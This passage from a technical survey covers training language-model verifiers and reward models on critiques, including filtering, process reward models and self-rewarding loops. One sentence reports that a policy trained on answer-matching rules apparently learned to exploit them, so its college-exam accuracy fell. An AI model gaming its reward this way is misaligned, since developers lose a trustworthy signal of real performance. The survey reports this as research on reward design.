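The method doesn't require a stronger model or a person to write critiques. Any solution that reached the right answer could serve as the reference, including one from the model being evaluated. Comparing two solutions is easier than finding an error unaided, so the judge relies less on guessing.

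The majority rule in step 3 partly guards against bad labels. Zhang and colleagues note that their program sometimes rejected right answers and sometimes passed solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. When several informed critiques disagree with the program's label, the label may be wrong, and dropping the solution is safer than training on the critiques that match the label.

Verifiers with 7 billion parameters tried to pick the best of 16 solutions to each test problem. Those trained on critiques written with a reference picked a correct solution 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.8% for those trained on critiques written without one. Adding the reference removed about a third of the errors, a large effect for a change to the prompt that produced the training data.

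Training on two or four critiques of each solution also gave better results than training on one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this works like an ensemble, since different critiques contain different mistakes and the verifier is less likely to learn any particular mistake. If so, extra critiques won't help with a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Reference-guided grading has its own weaknesses. A problem that the model never solves has no reference unless a person has written one, so the hardest problems can drop out of the training set. A judge may also mark a valid step as wrong because the reference took another route. Some of the reference's influence also remains after step 4. In examples from the trained verifiers, the critiques still give an "Expected Answer" for each step, which the verifier now has to work out itself. This can be useful, as when one solution gave $8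 as the price of two $10 subscriptions with a 20% discount, and the verifier wrote that they should cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it. But when the verifier gets the expected answer wrong, it will reject a correct step.

For a few tasks, a program can write the critiques. Zhang and colleagues did this for sorting words alphabetically, where a correct critique only has to check each neighboring pair of words. Verifiers trained on these error-free critiques chose among solutions almost as well as a perfect verifier would. This result suggests that errors in the critiques, more than the training method, limit what a verifier can learn.

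### Building pairs with a known worse answer

Open-ended questions have no final answer to check, so a developer needs another source of labels. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) made pairs of answers in which one was meant to be worse, then kept only the critiques whose verdict favored the other answer.

The researchers took 20,582 reasoning prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, answered each prompt. It then wrote a similar prompt with a different meaning and a good answer to that new prompt. This second answer is well written, but it is the worse response to the original prompt because it answers a different question. For example, if a user asks how to halve a recipe, the worse answer might explain how to double it.

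Wang and colleagues showed the judge both answers in random order and sampled 15 judgments of each pair. They threw out the judgments with the wrong verdict and kept one of the rest at random. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the pair. They also balanced the number of verdicts for the first and second positions so that the judge wouldn't learn to favor one. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the result, used the new model to generate the next round of judgments, and fine-tuned the original model again on the new judgments.

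Over five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.4% to 88.3%, or 88.7% with a majority vote over 32 judgments. Wang and colleagues compare this with 85.6% for the same model after one round of training on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-labeled examples. A fairer comparison is with repeated rounds on HelpSteer2, which reached 87.0%. The constructed pairs did worse than these human labels after one round, at 83.9%, but slightly better when both had several rounds.

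The way the worse answer is made affects the judge's score. When the researchers asked for a bad answer to the original prompt, the judge scored 80.7% after one round of training, compared with 83.8% for the modified-prompt method. Deliberately bad answers may be so easy to spot that a judge can choose correctly without learning much.

The same problem may affect the modified-prompt pairs to a lesser degree. All the training prompts were reasoning prompts, but over five rounds accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on its hard chat questions rose from 58.9% to 84.2%. Training on HelpSteer2 reached up to 87.8% on reasoning. A critique of a modified-prompt pair can be sound just by pointing out that one answer does not address the question, without checking the reasoning. One round on pairs of right and wrong GSM8K solutions, where the critique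 has to find an error, gave 83.0% on reasoning, compared with 81.6% for one round on the modified-prompt pairs.

Gains were also smaller on human-labeled pairs. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, and accuracy on HelpSteer2's test pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

This filter is lenient. A judge that guesses will almost certainly get at least one of 15 verdicts right, so dropping pairs with no correct verdict removes only those where the judge is consistently wrong. The way the pairs are constructed doesn't guarantee correct labels either, since the normal answer may also be bad. The method also relies on human input elsewhere. Wang and colleagues assume a starting model that already reflects human preferences reasonably well, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that many methods of this kind keep human-written prompts or judging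 formats.

### The dispute over unfiltered critiques

Some researchers have trained on critiques without filtering them and still got better reward models. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) built CLoud, a model that writes a critique of an answer and then scores the answer. A small output layer produces the score, as in a scalar reward model, but it uses the critique as well as the prompt and the answer.

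Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, first chose the better answer in each pair and wrote a critique of each answer. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model to write similar critiques. They then had it critique all the answers itself, replaced the large model's critiques with these, and trained it on two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c,z_c) - r(x,y_r,z_r)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

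where $z_c$ and $z_r$ are the critiques of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second keeps the model able to write critiques. The verdict filter could not have worked here, because the prompt told the large model not to give a score.

On RewardBench, CLoud beat scalar reward models trained on the same pairs by 4.65 percentage points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 with 70 billion. When Ankner and colleagues used the models to pick the best of 16 answers to Arena Hard prompts, the win rate against a fixed opponent rose by 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively. Llama-3.1-405B judged those answers and also supplied the training labels and the first critiques, so the RewardBench result is more independent.

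Zhang and colleagues object that CLoud's critiques "are not filtered for correctness", which they expect to produce poor verification reasoning. They didn't test CLoud, and their ablation measured the benefit of a reference solution, not of a filter. Their evidence comes from math problems with checkable answers, where a verifier must judge whether a single solution is right, while CLoud's comes mostly from preferences between two answers. The two overlap on RewardBench's reasoning questions. CLoud beat the scalar models there at both sizes, but it only had to rank a better answer above a worse one.

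Bad critiques may have done less damage to CLoud than to the verifiers of Zhang and colleagues because the models produce their scores differently. In the verifiers' training examples, the verdict comes after the critique and agrees with it, so the verifiers learn to follow their own reasoning. CLoud's scoring layer learns from the preference label regardless of what the critique contains, so it can learn to give critiques little weight on the kinds of questions where they are unreliable.

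One of CLoud's published examples has a bad critique and a correct ranking. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, and the rejected solution gives −1. The 8-billion-parameter CLoud model wrote that −1 was the only valid solution, yet it scored the correct solution higher (0.0027 versus −0.0149). It's hard to give the scoring layer much credit for this, because under the Bradley-Terry model that gap means only a 50.4% chance that the correct solution is better.

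Ankner and colleagues also found that better critiques don't always make better training data. They tested two sizes of the smaller model. Training the scoring layer on the large model's critiques instead of the smaller model's own lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 5.60 points at the lower size and 3.03 at the higher. In use, the scoring layer receives the smaller model's critiques, so it has to be trained on critiques with the same patterns and mistakes. Heavily editing or filtering the training critiques for this kind of model could create a similar mismatch between training and use.

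### Critiques supplied by another model

The mismatch disappears if the same outside model writes the critiques in training and in use. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, with six models as critics. They added each critic's unfiltered comments to the answers in 5,000 human-labeled pairs and trained scalar reward models on the combined text. At test time, the same critic commented on the new answers.

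The results depended heavily on the critic. When the starting point was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, critiques from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 54.5% to 75.0%. Critiques from the Llama 2 chat model of the same size lowered reasoning accuracy from 54.5% to 43.1% and safety accuracy from 60.0% to 38.8%. A developer who skips filtering therefore needs other evidence that the critic is good enough.

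Strong starting models gained less from critiques. Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, had already learned from a large amount of preference data. GPT-4-Turbo's critiques raised Command R's accuracy on hard chat questions from 73.9% to 82.5%, but lowered it on reasoning questions from 90.3% to 87.1%. Critiques from the other five models also lowered its reasoning accuracy.

Ye and colleagues estimate that one pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs, because training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4-Turbo's critiques gave better results than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques. With critiques from Command R+, a larger Cohere model, the advantage had mostly disappeared by 200,000 pairs. The estimate also somewhat overstates the critiques' value, since the reward model is given GPT-4-Turbo's critique of every test answer, while the comparison model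 is given only the answer.

The researchers tried to rule out this explanation by asking Command R+ to score the answers directly. It got only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs right, far fewer than the reward models that were given its critiques. But many of its errors were ties, which counted as wrong. A model that gives both answers the same score may still have some information about which is better, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from written reasoning and how much from a strong model's judgment.

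Even useful critiques contained many errors. Ye and colleagues automatically measured the share of claims that were factually accurate in critiques from five models. It ranged from 63% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 77% for Command R+. A scalar reward model can apparently benefit from critiques like these, but a generative verifier trained to write them would learn to make false claims.

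### Filtering a model's own critiques

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing filtering directly in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*. Their method, Critic-RM, also gives a numerical reward after a critique, but the model that will become the reward model writes all the critiques. The researchers then filter these critiques against existing preference labels.

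For each answer, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote ten critiques, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers kept a pair only if the chosen answer had a higher average score than the rejected one. They then refined the critiques of the remaining pairs in one of two ways. In the first, the model summarized the ten critiques into new ones that kept the common points. In the second, it rated each critique from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept the top two.

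The averaging filter removes whole pairs but not individual critiques. Suppose three critiques score the chosen answer 8, 8 and 3, while three score the rejected answer 5, 5 and 6. The averages are 6.3 and 5.3, so the filter keeps the pair, including the critique that gave the better answer a 3. The refinement step may remove that critique, but it relies on the same model to evaluate its own work. If the scores are pure noise, about half the pairs will pass, as with the ordinary filter.

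Yu and colleagues trained several kinds of reward model on the same pairs, starting from the same model, and tested them on RewardBench:

| Reward model | All questions | Hard chat |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, no critiques | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| Method of Ye and colleagues | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| CLoud | 87.6% | 75.6% |
| Critic-RM, summarized critiques | 89.6% | 77.0% |
| Critic-RM, top-rated critiques | 90.5% | 79.6% |

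Training on unfiltered critiques raised accuracy by about one point over the scalar model, and Critic-RM raised it by three to four. (Yu and colleagues report gains of 3.7% to 4.7%, which are relative to the scalar model's score.) The table doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because Critic-RM also uses a different training schedule, which concentrates first on writing critiques and later on predicting rewards. In a separate ablation that does isolate it, removing the filter lowered accuracy, most of all on hard chat questions, where the worse answer looks attractive.

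Zhang and colleagues predicted that unfiltered critiques would do worst on reasoning. Yu and colleagues' breakdown by question type can't settle this, because it seems to switch the reasoning and safety scores of some models. It lists the judge from *Self-Taught Evaluators* at 91.5% on reasoning and 81.0% on safety, the reverse of the original figures.

There is better evidence that the critiques themselves improved. Yu and colleagues gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, critiques of answers to reasoning problems and asked it to correct the answers. After correction, 74.3% of the answers were right with critiques from the summarizing version of Critic-RM, 69.6% with CLoud's, and 67.0% with the untrained 70-billion-parameter model's. A critique must contain some usable information to help with a correction, so this test is harder to pass by luck than a yes/no verdict. All the reward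 models in this comparison started from the same model, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other starting models might give different results.

Together, these results support Zhang and colleagues on the value of filtering, but not the stronger idea that unfiltered critiques are useless. Filtering matters most when the trained model relies on its own critique to reach a verdict. When a separate layer learns the reward from reliable labels, unfiltered critiques can still help.

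### What to inspect by hand

None of these filters measures how many unsound critiques remain, so someone has to read a sample before training. A random sample of 100 remaining critiques is enough for a rough estimate. If 20 are unsound, the true share is probably between 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to tell a batch with 11% unsound critiques from one with 43%. Whoever reads the sample should draw critiques of correct and incorrect answers separately, because a lenient judge's critiques of correct answers pass the filter easily.

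It helps to break each critique into separate claims. *EnGRICH* (2026), a method for improving generative reward models with human critiques, includes a prompt for doing this with a language model. The model must support each claim with a word-for-word quotation, include vague praise and unsupported assertions, leave mistakes uncorrected, and never infer a reason from the verdict. A critique that contains only a verdict has no claims. These rules also suit human readers, who may be tempted to read a good reason into a critique whose conclusion is right.

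The reader then checks each claim against the answer. An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why one correct objection isn't enough. Carol spends four hours writing a song, two hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the problem asks what percentage of the time she spent editing. The solution correctly adds up 7.5 hours, but then divides 90 by 7.5 and gets 12% instead of 20%. The trained verifier concluded that the solution was wrong and correctly objected to dividing minutes by hours. But it also marked the previous step as incorrect for not converting 90 minutes to 1.5 hours, even though that step had used 1.5. Filtering by verdict would keep this critique, and a model trained on it would learn to reject a correct step.

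Several other faults are easy to miss on a quick reading. A critique may list only strengths and then reject the answer. It may criticize something the answer never said, or attribute one answer's mistake to the other. A critique written with a reference solution may cite it as proof, which teaches the trained model to cite a solution it won't have. With constructed pairs, the reader should check that the supposedly worse answer really is worse, and that the critiques do more than point out that it doesn't answer the question asked.

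The developer should also review the discarded critiques, especially where most critiques of an answer disagreed with its label. If many of them are sound, the developer should correct the labels before filtering anything else.

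## Training a verifier that reasons before it answers yes or no

The classic verifier, like a scalar reward model, outputs a number without written reasoning. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues instead kept the model's ordinary text output and had it give its verdict as a word. They built one version that answers immediately and another that writes a critique first.

### The word "Yes" as a score

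A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, so any task that a developer can phrase as text can use the same training. For the direct version, each training example contained a problem $x$, a solution $y$, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the right word. In use, the solution's score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes":

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y)$$

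The critique-writing version learned from examples with a critique between the solution and the verdict. These were the critiques that Gemini 1.0 Pro had written with a reference solution in view. In use, the verifier writes its own critique $c$ without a reference, and the probability of "Yes" then depends on that critique as well. Because any one critique can contain a mistake, Zhang and colleagues sampled $K = 32$ of them and averaged:

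$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_k)$$

They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities. After a critique, the probability of "yes" tends to be close to 0 or 1, so the average is usually close to the share of critiques that accept the solution.

The same model can also learn to solve problems. Zhang and colleagues added correct solutions to the training data and minimized

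$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{verify}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}$$

where both terms are the ordinary next-token loss, the first on verdicts (with any critiques) and the second on correct solutions. The weight $\lambda$ was 1/4 for GSM8K, the grade-school math problems. Leaving out the solutions ($\lambda = 0$) made both versions worse on every task, and giving them too much weight also hurt. One likely reason for the benefit is that a critique often has to work out what a step should have said, which is the same skill as solving the problem. Training on critiques helped with solving, too. A model that had learned both tasks was more likely to produce at least one correct solution in a batch than a model that had learned only to solve.

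### The streaming problem

In one GSM8K test problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and gets Netflix for $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he saves 20% by taking both, so the pair costs $16. He pays $26 in total and saves $34.

The solution being graded treats $8 as the price of the pair, although the problem says $8 each. It adds $10 for Netflix and subtracts the $18 total from $60 to get $42. The arithmetic is otherwise correct, and the scalar verifier scored the solution 0.999. The critique-writing verifier marked the $8 as incorrect and used the correct price to reach $34. Its score, averaged over 32 critiques, was 0.0015. One confident "Yes" would have raised that average to about 0.03, so almost certainly all 32 critiques rejected the solution.

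The critiques disagreed about other errors. The solution in which Carol spent 12% of her time editing scored 0.25, as if about eight of the 32 critiques had accepted it. That score can still be low enough for best-of-N, where a wrong solution only has to score lower than a right one.

A verifier can give a wrong solution a low score without finding the error. In another test problem, John was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago and is now 28, which makes Jim 24. The solution used a wrong equation and got 44. The verifier marked the equation as correct, calculated 24 itself, and placed the error in the last line, where the 44 appeared. This critique is good enough to choose between solutions, but someone using it to repair the solution would start in the wrong place.

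### What the critiques added

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers from Gemma, Google's family of small open models, to choose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a single Gemini solution was right 73% of the time. When a 9-billion-parameter verifier that writes critiques chose the best of 16 solutions, accuracy rose to 93.4%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, choosing among 32 solutions raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6%, even though the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems.

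The same verifiers also chose among 32 answers to questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams:

| Subject | One answer | Scalar verifier | Critique-writing verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

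Most of the improvement comes from having a verifier at all. The critiques add between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points, with the larger gains in the two harder subjects. Those subjects have only about 100 questions each, so the critiques changed the result on three or four questions.

The direct version performed about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, which suggests that most of the gain came from the written reasoning rather than from replacing a numeric score with a yes-or-no answer. Training also mattered, because the small Gemma verifiers did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to judge with the same number of critiques, even though Gemini had written the critiques they learned from. Gemini had a reference solution when it wrote those critiques, but not when it judged solutions in the test.

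The absolute scores are now of historical interest. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) gave 100 MATH problems to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It answered 96.7% correctly on its first attempt, which leaves a verifier little to improve.

### Writing critiques or sampling more solutions

On MATH, the critique-writing verifier needed five solutions to match the scalar verifier's result with 32. But it wrote 32 critiques of each solution, or 160 in all, while the scalar verifier wrote none.

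A developer could spend that computation on more solutions and choose the most common final answer. This is called *self-consistency*, or simply voting, and it needs no verifier. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal computation. If a critique is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution (a different $\lambda$ from the one above), then sampling $S$ solutions and writing $V$ critiques of each costs

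$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

measured in solutions. Their trained verifier wrote critiques up to twice as long as a solution, so with 32 critiques each solution cost as much as 65 solutions without critiques. Counting only solutions, the verifier seemed four times as efficient as voting. Counting everything, a quarter of the solutions at 65 times the price comes to about 16 times the computation. Using fewer critiques per solution is cheaper, but voting still won at low budgets:

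| Model and test | Computation to match voting | Gain over voting at a high budget |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% for 128 times the computation |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% for 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% for 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% for 16 times |

AIME is a difficult American high school math competition, and QwQ-32B is a model trained to reason at length. The two smaller models were trained as verifiers, while the two larger ones were only prompted. The smallest gains are uncertain because the MATH tests used 128 problems, and 1.7% of those is about two.

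Voting works better at first because a verifier cannot select a correct answer that the model never produced. But after about 128 solutions, generating more stopped helping. In some of the remaining failures, the correct answer appears but a wrong one is more common, and a critique can lead the verifier to select the correct one. This fits the finding that verification helped most on hard problems, by up to 30% relative to voting on the hardest level of MATH. On AIME 2024, verification nearly doubled the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 times the computation.

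Singhi and colleagues also measured how to divide a growing computing budget $C$ between solutions and critiques. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and of critiques per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the computation, a developer should sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and write about 2.5 times as many critiques of each. A trained verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

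### Combining a cheap score with a vote

Developers can also weight each vote by a verifier's score. Suppose five of eight solutions to the streaming problem give $42 and three give $34. Plain voting picks $42. If a verifier scores each wrong solution 0.1 and each right one 0.9, the totals are 0.5 for $42 and 2.7 for $34, so the weighted vote picks $34.

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a scalar verifier with only 1.5 billion parameters was useful in this role. They sampled 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem from a 32-billion-parameter model. Voting got 66.6% right. Taking the solution with the highest score got only 60.8%, because sampling more solutions makes it more likely that a wrong one gets a very high score. Weighted voting got 68.8%, and a variant that penalizes answers with few supporters got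 69.1%.

The small scalar verifier added about 2% to the computation needed to generate the solutions. Heimdall, a verifier with 32 billion parameters that writes critiques, used more than 1.5 times as much computation to critique each solution once as it took to generate them all. On a single graphics processor, generating the 32 solutions took 24 minutes. The scalar verifier scored them in under two seconds, while Heimdall took 57 minutes to write two critiques of each.

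Heimdall did outperform the small scalar verifier at high compute budgets. With two critiques per solution, it overtook the scalar verifier at roughly the compute needed to generate 35 solutions. The comparison somewhat favors the scalar verifier, because Heimdall is about 21 times larger. Even so, a scalar verifier of Heimdall's size would probably use less than a third as much compute as one round of Heimdall's critiques.

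A small test on newer models also found no clear advantage for written checking. Gupta and colleagues used a system of open models that rewrites a solution as separate steps, has language model judges check them, and either certifies the answer or declines. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it certified answers in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those were correct. Voting over eight solutions, which used about as many output tokens, also answered 35% of the questions when it accepted only answers with enough agreement, and 82.9% of those were correct. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so either method could be better. Some of the system's computation never led to any judging. In a diagnostic run of a similar setup, 52 of 88 completed problems ended before a judge received any steps.

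*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) selects answers by agreement among models from different families instead of copies of one model. A panel of three open models beat ordinary voting on every test set where scores were not already close to the maximum.

Voting works only if a program can check whether two answers are the same. That is easy for multiple-choice letters, harder for algebraic expressions, and usually impossible for essays.

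### When a verifier doesn't need a critique

A verifier's job is much easier when it is always given the correct answer. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier to compare the last step of a solution with an expert's reference answer and output only a yes or no verdict. They first trained a policy with reinforcement learning, using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, and saved 160,000 of the judge's verdicts. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on this data, which contained no critiques.

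They then used the verifier to train new policies on school mathematics and on college exam questions in subjects from medicine to law. The table gives the policies' accuracy with yes/no rewards and one of the three training algorithms they tried:

| Source of the reward | Mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rules | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| 72-billion-parameter judge | 61.6% | 28.4% |
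| Trained 7-billion-parameter verifier | 63.0% | 28.1% |

The small verifier did about as well as the judge it had learned from. Using its probability as the reward instead of a yes or no raised accuracy on the college questions to 30.0% and made no real difference in mathematics. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 examples, accuracy on the college questions rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rules. The rules gave credit whenever the reference answer appeared in the response, so the policy may have learned to exploit them.

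The 72-billion-parameter model also graded the final tests, which favors policies trained on its verdicts or on those of a verifier trained to copy it. Su and colleagues compared its grades with GPT-4o's and found close agreement (Cohen's kappa above 0.86). This reduces the concern, although the two models may still share some errors.

These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues because the tasks differ. A verifier with a reference answer has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, while a verifier without one has to determine whether the solution is right, which can be as hard as finding its first mistake. Su and colleagues didn't test a critique-writing verifier on their task, so their results don't show how much a critique would add. A developer with reliable reference answers should therefore start with a verifier that answers without writing a critique,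 since it takes less compute.

### Verifiers that check each step

The critique of the problem about John and Jim reached the right verdict but identified the wrong line as the error. A *process reward model* is a verifier that judges each step of a solution separately. It can locate errors and guide a search by discarding a bad partial solution before the model finishes it. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), a generative process reward model writes a critique of a step, then uses that critique to score the step.

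Labels for individual solution steps are expensive. PRM800K, a public set of human judgments on math solutions, contains about 712,000 such labels. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used only about 8,000 to train ThinkPRM, a verifier that writes critiques. They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to check PRM800K solutions step by step, then fine-tuned models on 1,000 critiques in which every step's verdict matched the human label.

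This filter is much stricter than one that checks only the final verdict. The critiques covered about eight steps on average, and random guesses on eight steps would match all the labels once in 256 tries. Both filters, however, let through a lenient judge's critiques of correct solutions. Khalifa and colleagues also tried filtering by the final verdict alone, which kept almost twice as many critiques (128,000 instead of 65,000) but produced a substantially worse verifier.

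ThinkPRM did better than a scalar step verifier built from the same model and trained on all 712,000 labels. In choosing among solutions outside mathematics, ThinkPRM led by 8 percentage points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems. Some of its improvement over the untrained model came from learning to reach a verdict. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted reasoning models to verify without training them, the models often repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, or solved the problem from scratch and never gave a verdict in the required form.

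Khalifa and colleagues also found that once ThinkPRM marks one step as wrong, it becomes more likely to reject later steps. Zhang and colleagues' verifier had shown the same pattern in a critique of a solution that simplified √53 to 9, rejecting the second and third steps only because the first was incorrect.

Two later methods need no step labels from people. *ScalePRM* (2025) samples 16 critiques of each solution and uses the agreement among them to choose one to train on. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, which uses only verification labels for whole solutions. In TIPS, a model writes a critique, labels every step, and then gives an overall verdict. The reward is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the step labels. GRPO then makes the entire output, including the step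 labels, more or less likely.

Fan and colleagues tested this on ProcessBench, where a verifier must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with errors and on solutions without them:

| Verifier | Labels used in training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted | None | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking with TIPS | 3,200 solution labels | 85.2 |
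| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with TIPS | 3,200 solution labels | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct with ImplicitPRM, no critique | 3,200 solution labels | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, no critique | Estimated and model-written step labels | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | None | 79.4 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus, prompted | None | 79.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted | None | 87.9 |

The third and fourth rows give the clearest evidence that written reasoning helps, because the starting model and amount of labeled data are the same. Labels for whole solutions taught the model little about where errors were when it wrote no critique. Even with 197,000 labels, ImplicitPRM reached only 41.5. The training methods also differ, so the critique may not account for the whole gap.

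Fan and colleagues give ThinkPRM an overall score of 59.1 on ProcessBench and about 53 on its two hardest parts. Khalifa and colleagues report that training raised their smallest model's score on those parts by more than 70 points, and that a larger model did better still. The two groups probably scored the test differently, so their figures aren't comparable.

Labels for whole solutions worked well for TIPS but badly as a filter for ThinkPRM. This is probably because critiques that reach the right verdict by luck pass the filter and become examples to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning compares several critiques of the same solution. Sound critiques receive more reward on average than guesses, so guessing becomes rarer.

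Fan and colleagues offer a more formal argument. Let $Z$ be the critique, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true label for the whole solution, and $R$ what the model already represents before it writes anything. Then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information the critique carries about the steps. The right side contains the initial uncertainty about whether the solution is correct, the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate $P_e$, and the uncertainty that would remain if every step label were known. If the initial uncertainty is 1 bit, the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine whether the solution is correct, the critique must carry at least 0.53 bits about the steps.

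That guarantee is limited, because a verifier could satisfy the bound without locating any error. Detecting only that a solution contains an error somewhere already provides information about its steps. The ProcessBench scores are therefore better evidence that TIPS teaches a model to find errors.

The bound suggests that the method should struggle with AI agents that search the web or use other tools. These agents can make a bad move, recover, and still complete their task, so the outcome is weaker evidence about each step. On a test of such agents, TIPS raised the thinking model's accuracy at finding the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

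## Self-rewarding: a model that labels its own answers

A reward model or verifier usually stays fixed while the policy learns from it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that this limits the policy, because a fixed reward model can't improve during training. They instead used one model that answers prompts, judges its own answers and trains on the resulting preference labels. The updated model then repeats the process.

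### How the loop works

Yuan and colleagues started with Meta's Llama 2 70B, before any fine-tuning. Their training examples came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They used 3,200 top-ranked answers to train the model to follow instructions and 1,630 judgments to train it to evaluate answers.

Open Assistant contains rankings but no critiques, so the researchers had a copy of the model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers write the judgments. They kept the judgments whose scores ranked the answers as humans had. They also removed some judgments that gave a 4, because the model gave that score very often.

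Fine-tuning on both sets produced Model 1. Each round after that had five steps:

1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, a separate model that stayed the same throughout, wrote new prompts in the style of the seed examples.
2. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model judged each answer three times, each time writing a justification of up to 100 words and then a score out of five. The researchers averaged the three scores.
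4. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. If the two scores were equal, the researchers dropped the pair.
5. DPO trained the model on these pairs, which produced the model for the next round.

If the four averages are 4.0, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.7, the pair consists of the answers that scored 4.0 and 2.7. This leaves two answers unused, but random variation in the scores is less likely to reverse a gap of 1.3 than the gap of 0.3 between the top two. Model 1 labeled the 3,964 pairs that trained Model 2, and Model 2 labeled the 6,942 pairs that trained Model 3.

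The rubric is additive. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for usefully answering the basics. It earns a fourth if it reads like a direct, well-organized reply from an AI assistant, and a fifth if it is expertly tailored to the user with nothing superfluous.

The form of the rubric greatly affected how often the model agreed with human rankings. Before any training as a judge, the model agreed on 65.1% of pairs with the additive rubric, but on only 26.6% when the prompt described five separate quality levels and asked it to pick one. Yuan and colleagues think the additive version works better because it divides the decision into smaller ones.

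### What changed over the rounds

The first column below shows the model fine-tuned only on the 3,200 answers:

| | No judge training | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | – | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: math, code, reasoning (out of 10) | 3.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: other categories (out of 10) | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
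| GSM8K | 50.7% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

Two rounds of self-labeling doubled the win rate. The model also became a better judge, even though the new training data contained no judgments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the instructions for judging.

The evidence for that second improvement is weak. Of the 16.6-point gain in agreement, 13.6 points came from the seed judgments. The loop itself added 3.0 points on a test set of 541 answers, which is about 15 of the roughly 500 pairs those answers make. It is safer to conclude that the model's judging did not get worse.

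The seed judgments were also important to the training loop. Without them, the model often failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were mostly 4s. The first round then produced only 541 usable pairs, and the later models improved much less.

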